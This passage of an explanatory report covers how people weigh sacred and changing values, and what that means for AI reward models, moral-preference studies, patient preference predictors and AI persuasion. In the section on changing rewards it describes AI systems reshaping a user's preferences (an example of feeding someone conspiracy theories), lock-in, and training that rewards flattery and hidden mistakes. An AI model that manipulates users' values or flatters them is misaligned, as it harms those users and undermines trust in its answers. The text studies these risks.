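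If the ratings are weights, the experience of parenthood accounts for about 16% of the total. Reuter and Messerli argue that a choice can be rational as long as this share is below half. But a 16% weight can still settle a decision when the other considerations are evenly balanced, which is when people find it hardest to decide.

Chituc and colleagues also suspected that people gave the experience less weight because they couldn't judge it. A person who knows nothing about diamonds may choose by size, even though they would care about clarity if they could judge it. To test this, the researchers asked 100 participants whether they would take an imaginary 24-hour visit to their own future as a parent, which they would remember perfectly. Seventy-six said yes. Among those who wanted children but weren't certain, 96% said yes, compared with 47% of those who were certain they didn't want any.

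Most of those who accepted wanted to see what being a parent was like, so they evidently cared about the experience. But a day in the future would also reveal who their partner was and whether the child was healthy. And 24 hours might not be long enough to change their values, in which case they would experience a parent's life with a childless person's values. *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions* (2024) presents further evidence that people care about the experience but give it little weight because they can't know it in advance.

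*How people make the most important decisions in their lives*, a 2025 preprint, combines five studies of decisions people had actually made, such as migrating, divorcing or changing career, in Britain, the United States, India, Nigeria and Germany. In every country, people mostly used simple strategies, and those who did were as satisfied with the results as those who deliberated in more complex ways. Yet in the Western countries, most people advised others to weigh everything up and look for the best option.

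That is some comfort to anyone who can't do Paul's calculation, but people judge the outcome by the values they have afterwards, so their satisfaction may partly reflect how the decision changed them. People who chose simply may also have faced easier choices. Researchers can't settle this by assigning people to emigrate or divorce. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that psychedelic drugs are one of the few ways to produce transformative experiences in the lab, and that researchers still don't know whether such changes are usually sudden or gradual.

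### When does a changed person seem like someone else?

Some of these arguments assume that a person with very different values is, in some sense, a different person. Most people seem to agree, at least about moral values. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked people to imagine someone losing various mental abilities and traits. People thought losing one's moral character changed a person's identity more than losing memories or desires did. The following year, Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. Patients whose moral character had changed seemed the least like themselves to their relatives, while memory loss made much less difference.

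According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Molouki and colleagues found in 2020 that negative and unwanted changes seem more drastic than positive ones, apparently because people expect to improve. Kevin Tobia found a similar difference in 2015 using the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. People were more inclined to say Gage was no longer the same man when, in the story, he went from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind.

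Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that "not the same person" may only mean "very different". A wife who says it about her husband doesn't think that he has died. If they are right, these studies show which changes people find most important, but not that the earlier person no longer exists.

The difference between improvement and decline also poses a problem for anyone who wants to give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit land and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife to think of him as dead if he ever loses his ideals. A conservative uncle might expect the same change but see it as a sign of maturity.

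## What follows for AI systems that learn human preferences?

AI companies usually train chatbots partly on human choices. People compare two answers and pick the better one, developers fit a reward model to these choices, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Some researchers fit similar models to moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. Turning choices into scores works less well when people refuse to trade one value for another, make different choices from day to day, or later change what they care about.

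### From choices to scores

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that someone prefers option A to option B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Developers adjust the scores until the formula makes the recorded choices as likely as possible.

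The model uses features to score options that nobody has compared yet. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) scored each kidney patient with a weighted sum of features such as years of life gained and number of dependents. With invented weights of 0.1 points per year and 0.6 per dependent, one dependent would count as much as six years of life gained.

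The formula is a special case of what Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call Boltzmann rationality. In that model, the probability of a choice is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility),

where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

Both formulas put every option on one scale. No set of scores fits someone who consistently thinks A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. The scale also can't represent a person who considers two options impossible to compare, except by treating them as equally good.

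A weighted sum also assumes that any value can be traded for any other at some rate. It cannot represent a person who would never give up a forest for jobs, and it counts money as a benefit in every deal, though Ginges and colleagues found that adding money made absolutists angrier. More complex scoring rules can avoid some of these problems. But any finite gap between scores leaves some chance of choosing the lower-scoring option, so the formula can represent a choice that someone would never make only as a very rare one.

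Finally, developers usually collect the choices once. If people's values change afterwards, the scores stay the same until somebody collects new choices.

### When most people won't trade

Averaging can go badly wrong. In an invented example, 60% of people always keep a sacred value, and the other 40% weigh it against the sacrifice it requires. When the sacrifice is small, half of the second group keep the value, so 80% of people keep it overall. When the sacrifice doubles, everyone in the second group gives the value up, and the total falls to 60%.

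The score difference that fits each result is the natural logarithm of the share who keep the value divided by the share who don't, which is 1.39 when 80% keep it and 0.41 when 60% do. In a model that is linear in doublings, each further doubling lowers the difference by another 0.98 points.

| Cost of keeping the value | Share who really keep it | Model's score difference | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
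| Low | 80% | 1.39 | 80% |
| Double | 60% | 0.41 | 60% |
| Four times | 60% | −0.58 | 36% |
| Eight times | 60% | −1.56 | 17% |

The model fits both costs people were asked about but fails at the next one. Most people would never give up the value, but an AI system trained to raise this score would do so once the cost passed about 2.7 times the low level, where the difference reaches zero.

More data would help only partly. If developers also asked people about giving up four and eight times as much, the best-fitting line would be flatter, but it would still predict that only 49% keep the value at sixteen times. Real reward models are neural networks, which can learn that the share levels off, but only if the training data include choices where keeping the value means giving up a great deal. Even then, the average may not show which people are refusing. For example, the Ukrainian conjoint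 results fit a population in which some people refuse to give up territory and others bargain about as well as they fit one that gives territory a very high weight.

### What it costs to represent a refusal

One remedy is to model groups or individuals separately. In the example, a model with one group that never trades and another that does would correctly predict that 60% refuse at every higher cost. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found that models of individuals predicted choices better than group-level models in two datasets. But modeling individuals requires many choices from each person, because someone who has refused three offers may refuse every offer or may accept a larger one. Better predictions also don't settle what a shared system should do when 60% of its users refuse a trade that 40% would accept.

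Another remedy is a constraint, where the system rules out any option that violates the sacred value and picks the highest-scoring option from the rest. This protects the value no matter what else is lost, but developers have to define a violation. If any risk of harm counts, the system may have nothing left to choose, since nearly every medicine or building project carries some risk. If only risks above a limit count, somebody has to set the limit. Constraints also fail in tragic trade-offs where every option violates a constraint, such as when two dying children need the only available liver.

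A strict ordering avoids that deadlock by ranking the values. Options rarely tie exactly on the higher value, so designers might treat small differences as ties. This can make the choices circular. Suppose forest ranks above jobs, and plan A clears no forest and creates 100 jobs, plan B clears 6 hectares and creates 200, and plan C clears 12 hectares and creates 300. If differences under 10 hectares count as ties, B beats A on jobs and C beats B on jobs, but A beats C on forest. The system's choice then depends on which plans it compares first.

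### How stable are the moral choices that AI learns from?

All these methods need reliable answers. Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people answer consistently by asking them to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared in every session but in a different layout each time. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

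When nearly everyone agreed on a case, participants gave the same answer at least 99% of the time. In the contested cases of the second study, they gave their more common answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Someone who gives one answer 86% of the time will, if asked twice, give different answers about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), and a single survey has a 14% chance of recording their less common answer.

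People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they wavered more when their own weights put the two patients close together, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason their answers varied. Someone who is nearly indifferent may choose differently from one day to the next without having changed their values. But developers can't just leave out close cases, because those reveal the most about how a person trades one consideration against another.

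Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. People's preferences therefore seem to vary between sessions almost as much as they vary from person to person, though some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few choices. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated participants who always followed a strict ordering. Models of these participants agreed with each other on only 88.6% of pairs.

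The first study had a similar result, even though a weighted sum could have reproduced the strict ordering exactly. It used four features with three levels each, so weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 would always let the higher-ranked feature decide. The linear models still agreed on only 90.3% of pairs. A perfectly consistent set of priorities can therefore look unstable simply because too few questions were asked.

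Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers to repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Personal models made mistakes about 16 percentage points more often for the least stable participants than for the most stable. This gap is partly unavoidable, since no model can predict a choice that someone makes almost at random. But for the least stable group, models fitted to most of the earlier sessions also became less accurate over later questions, which suggests that some people's way of deciding changed.

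Other participants came to rely on fewer features, perhaps because they were tired or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should ignore the first kind of change and follow the second, but that choices alone don't show which occurred. Asking people for their reasons would help, although people aren't always good judges of their own reasons. Both studies used hypothetical patients and lasted no more than two weeks, so they are better evidence about wavering than about lasting changes in values.

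### How language models handle sacred values

Language models also learn moral patterns from the text they train on. Harvard University's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes a test in which Hubbard and colleagues gave several models the taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs that Hanselmann and Tanner had used with people. The models rated tragic trade-offs as difficult, as people do, but they chose between the two sacred values with more certainty than people did. A model may have learned from published research which choices people call difficult, so its ratings don't show that it weighs the values in a similar way.

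*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were sometimes less willing than people to trade one patient characteristic against another. The 289 human participants generally favoured younger patients, but could choose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age or health. These models came close to ranking one characteristic strictly above the others, though most people don't treat age or drinking as sacred.

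The models also rarely agreed to flip a coin, which human participants did much more often. Dickerson and colleagues then trained four small models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best model's accuracy in predicting further choices rose from 58% to 77%, but a simple decision tree did just as well. After training with a coin-flip option, the models used it more often, but mostly in cases where the person had made a definite choice, so they had not learned when people hesitate.

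*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested a real-world taboo and found the opposite result. Models played out nuclear crises, and 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use. The models mostly discussed nuclear weapons as a means to an end, with little sign of the taboo that has held since 1945. They may have behaved differently because it was a game, so this is weak evidence about what a model would advise in a real crisis. But it shows that a strong human taboo may have little effect on a model's choices, even though the model's training data presumably included a great deal about it.

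Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked the more basic question of whether a model's moral choices fit any ranking. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as physical harm or disloyalty. Each model saw six sets of violations, each in two orders, giving 60 sets of choices.

In 36 of the 60, the choices fitted a single ranking at least loosely, meaning that the model was always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked violation as the lower-ranked one. Only 8 fitted it with probabilities of 90% or more. Reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to fit one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok's ranking of physical harm fell from worst to second least bad.

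When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, much like most people's. For three of them, that ranking matched none of the separate sets, so it came only from the averaging. However, the models answered without reasoning first. Current models usually do reason first, which may make their choices more consistent.

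*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found even less structure in models' choices on trade-offs designed for AI systems. Of 48 pairings of a model with a type of trade-off, only 8.3% showed meaningfully coherent preferences, and 54.2% showed no detectable preference. Newer models may do better, but developers shouldn't assume that a model has stable priorities just because it gives sensible answers to a few dilemmas.

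### Rewards that change over time

Even a perfect record of someone's priorities can go out of date, and the AI system itself may change those priorities. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this by modifying the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an AI system that acts in steps. At each step, the system takes an action, the situation changes and the system receives a reward. In the standard model, the rule that sets the reward never changes. In the modified version, the rule represents what a person currently cares about, and the system's actions can alter it.

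In their example, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates each step with them at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further step with them at +100. If a step without them counts as 0, three steps add up as follows.

| Whose preferences count | Show conspiracy theories every time | Never show them |
|---|---|---|
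| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 |
| Bob's at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | 0 |
| Bob's at the end | +300 | 0 |

The system should leave Bob alone if it follows his original preferences, but change him if it follows his preferences at each moment or at the end. Pettigrew's weighting gives the original Bob three times as much weight as the final one. The result for changing him is −150, so this weighting favours leaving him alone.

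Common training methods determine which of a person's changing preferences count, without anyone stating the choice. A video recommender that learns from clicks uses the viewer's preferences at each moment, so it can get more clicks by making viewers easier to please. Chatbots are often trained on ratings that people give after reading the answers, which resembles using their final preferences. This training rewards flattery and hidden mistakes when they make an answer seem better.

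A system that learns someone's preferences once and then acts on them for a long time can keep those preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Suppose the system first learns Bob's preferences when he is already a conspiracy theorist. It would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest, it would try to win back his interest. Asking Bob for his preferences again wouldn't necessarily help, because he would say he wanted to stay as he was.

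Using the original preferences doesn't always prevent influence either. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every step as a poet at −10.

Planning fewer steps ahead removes some of these incentives. Changing Bob loses 100 points at first, so a system that considered only one step and used his current preferences would have no reason to change him. But it might still choose clickbait, which earns reward immediately and loses the viewer's trust later. A system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, but it also has more time to gain reward from changing people.

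Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Besides the three in Bob's table, they consider these five.

| Objective | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Uses the preferences the person would have developed without it | Can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| No influence | Uses current preferences but must leave their natural course unchanged | May leave the system with almost nothing it can do |
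| Short-sighted | Considers only the next step | Less capable, and may still choose clickbait |
| Privileged preferences | Uses one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which set is correct |
| Unanimous improvement | Acts only if no possible version of the person would prefer that it did nothing | Often permits only inaction |

These are toy examples with invented numbers, and real people's preferences are much harder to measure. Carroll and colleagues also assume that designers know what would happen if the system did nothing, which is hard to know for software that people use every day. But these limitations are no reason to trust any of the eight objectives, since each fails even in a simple case where designers know everything.

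The mathematics also doesn't show which influence is bad. Suppose the system persuades Bob to do painful physiotherapy, which he rates at −100 at first and +100 once he values it. The table would be the same, yet many people would now approve. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by changing the story behind their example. To prefer one case to the other, designers need a view about which changes are legitimate.

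### Should AI follow preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the focus on preferences is a mistake. They argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that some values can't be measured on a common scale. A system could instead keep a separate score for each value and rank two options only when one is at least as good as the other on every value. If one plan saved more forest and another created more jobs, the system would leave them unranked and could ask the user to decide.

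Leaving some options unranked fits sacred values better than a forced exchange rate does, but it doesn't remove the need to choose. If a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it, leaving the patients unranked doesn't determine who gets it. And if a system compared many values, few options would be better on all of them, so it would have to ask its users constantly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose holding general-purpose assistants to standards that suit their role and that the people affected would negotiate. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order some. A good human assistant might remind her of the first request and then respect her decision. That seems more sensible than calculating whether the earlier or the later Alice has the higher score.

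However, people would disagree about the role too. Some would want an assistant to hold Alice to her promise, just as some people sign instructions about their medical care because they don't trust their future selves. Groups with opposing sacred values may also find it no easier to agree on rules for an AI system than on the values themselves. The proposal has the advantage of letting people discuss the disagreement openly, but they may still not agree.

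In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) accept that AI will influence what people want and try to limit how it does so. They would let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being only within five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system must not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values |
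| Reflective endorsement | The person must not regret the result too much when looking back |
| Bounded influence | The system must not change preferences too far or too fast, compared with a chosen baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | The system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When unsure what the person wants, the system should keep their options open |

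The second constraint uses the person's final preferences, so it would permit what happened to Bob. The fourth would probably protect him, since conspiracy theories are usually false. But it wouldn't apply if a system gradually led someone to care more about wealth than family without telling them anything untrue.

Bounded influence might catch that change, but its formula compares a person's average expected preferences with and without the system, so opposite changes can cancel out. If a system were equally likely to make a user much more devout or much less devout, its measured influence could be zero. Measuring the expected size of the change, in either direction, would fix this.

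Requiring inner coherence may rule out some good influence. A system that had to keep people's inner conflict low might never point out a contradiction like the one Rokeach showed his students. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they haven't settled the limits, the baselines or how to measure any of this, so designers can't yet apply the constraints.

### Predicting what a patient would want

When a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues combined 16 studies and found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' choices 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that estimates an unconscious patient's wishes from those of similar people. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed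 a personalised version that would also learn from what the patient had written.

Unstable answers limit how accurate such a predictor can appear. If patients gave their usual answer 86% of the time, as participants did in some of the kidney cases, a program that always predicted their usual answer would still fail to match 14% of their answers. Some of the relatives' apparent mistakes may have the same cause. End-of-life wishes may be more stable than judgments about strangers' kidneys, especially among seriously ill people and those who have planned ahead, as Auriemma and colleagues found.

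A predictor trained on healthy people could recommend withholding treatment that patients would want. In Slevin's study, cancer patients were much more willing to accept harsh chemotherapy than people without cancer were. Response shift could add to the error if the predictor learned from quality-of-life ratings.

A predictor based on similar people is particularly risky for anyone with an unusual sacred value. If 95% of people of a patient's age would accept a blood transfusion, a program given only the patient's age would recommend one, even for a Jehovah's Witness who considered it forbidden. A personalised predictor might avoid the mistake if the patient had written about their faith. A safer design would treat any recorded refusal as a constraint and include a step for asking relatives about religious objections before making a prediction.

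Even if a model could predict a patient's preferences perfectly, someone would have to choose which period of her life it should predict. A woman with dementia may seem to enjoy her days, though she once said she would rather die than live this way. A model based on her earlier writings would predict what she wanted then. Pettigrew and Paul disagree about whether those earlier wishes should outweigh what she seems to want now, and better prediction won't settle that question.

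### Does talking to AI change moral views?

Experiments show that AI systems can influence moral judgments, at least briefly. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lok Chan and others in which people's judgments about kidney patients varied with the feedback they received and its supposed source. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues gave 767 Americans advice from ChatGPT about whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice argued for the sacrifice in some cases and against it in others. People's judgments tended to follow the advice even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and most people underestimated its effect on them.

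Longer conversations can have lasting effects. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that people who discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot believed it about 20% less afterwards, and that the reduction was still there two months later. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob, but they studied beliefs about facts, not values.

A much larger 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that conversations with the models could shift political opinions. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, which is worrying if we rely on people to resist false claims. But people can change a political opinion because they have learned a new fact or argument, so these shifts don't show that they reordered their values.

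None of these experiments tested whether people became willing to trade something they had refused to trade before. Most also involved a single conversation, whereas many people now consult chatbots every day. To find out whether daily use changes people's values, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different assistants for months and measure their value priorities and willingness to trade before and after.

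AI systems may push people's priorities in a consistent direction. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) tested language models on dilemmas from four online advice forums and found that the models consistently favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection. If millions of people received advice with the same slant, even a small effect on each could matter. But people can ignore advice, and the study didn't measure whether anyone followed it.

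The slant may also depend on what users reveal about themselves. *FaithfulBench* (2026) scored how well advice from five models supported the values of different traditions. For one Christian tradition, the average score was 0.09 when the user didn't mention their faith, 0.62 when they did, and 0.91 when the models also had guidance. The scores for Buddhism were 0.49, 0.67 and 0.85. If neither mentioned their religion, a Christian from that tradition would get advice that fitted their faith much less well than a Buddhist would, and might not notice.

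### Where developers need an ethical premise

Developers who only want to predict people's choices can apply this evidence without taking a moral position. They should ask about very large sacrifices as well as ordinary ones, or they will mistake people who refuse to trade away a commitment for people who are willing to bargain over it. They should repeat difficult questions on different days and record the date of each answer. They should also repeat them after events such as a serious diagnosis or a war, because a model based on older answers may no longer be accurate.

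Someone must still decide what the system should do with those predictions. In the invented example, a developer could follow the 60% and protect the sacred value whatever the consequences. But the other 40% might be harmed as a result, perhaps by losing their health or their jobs, and someone has to judge whether that is fair. The system could treat each user differently if the value concerned only that user's own life, but not if it concerned a shared forest or a national border.

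Treating a choice as noise can involve a moral judgment. Most people would agree that a choice made while exhausted should count for less, but it is less clear how to treat a choice made in grief, in fear or soon after a religious conversion. Researchers can measure how long the new priority lasts and whether the person later regrets acting on it. But a developer who waits for the person to return to normal has already assumed that the person's earlier values were the right ones.
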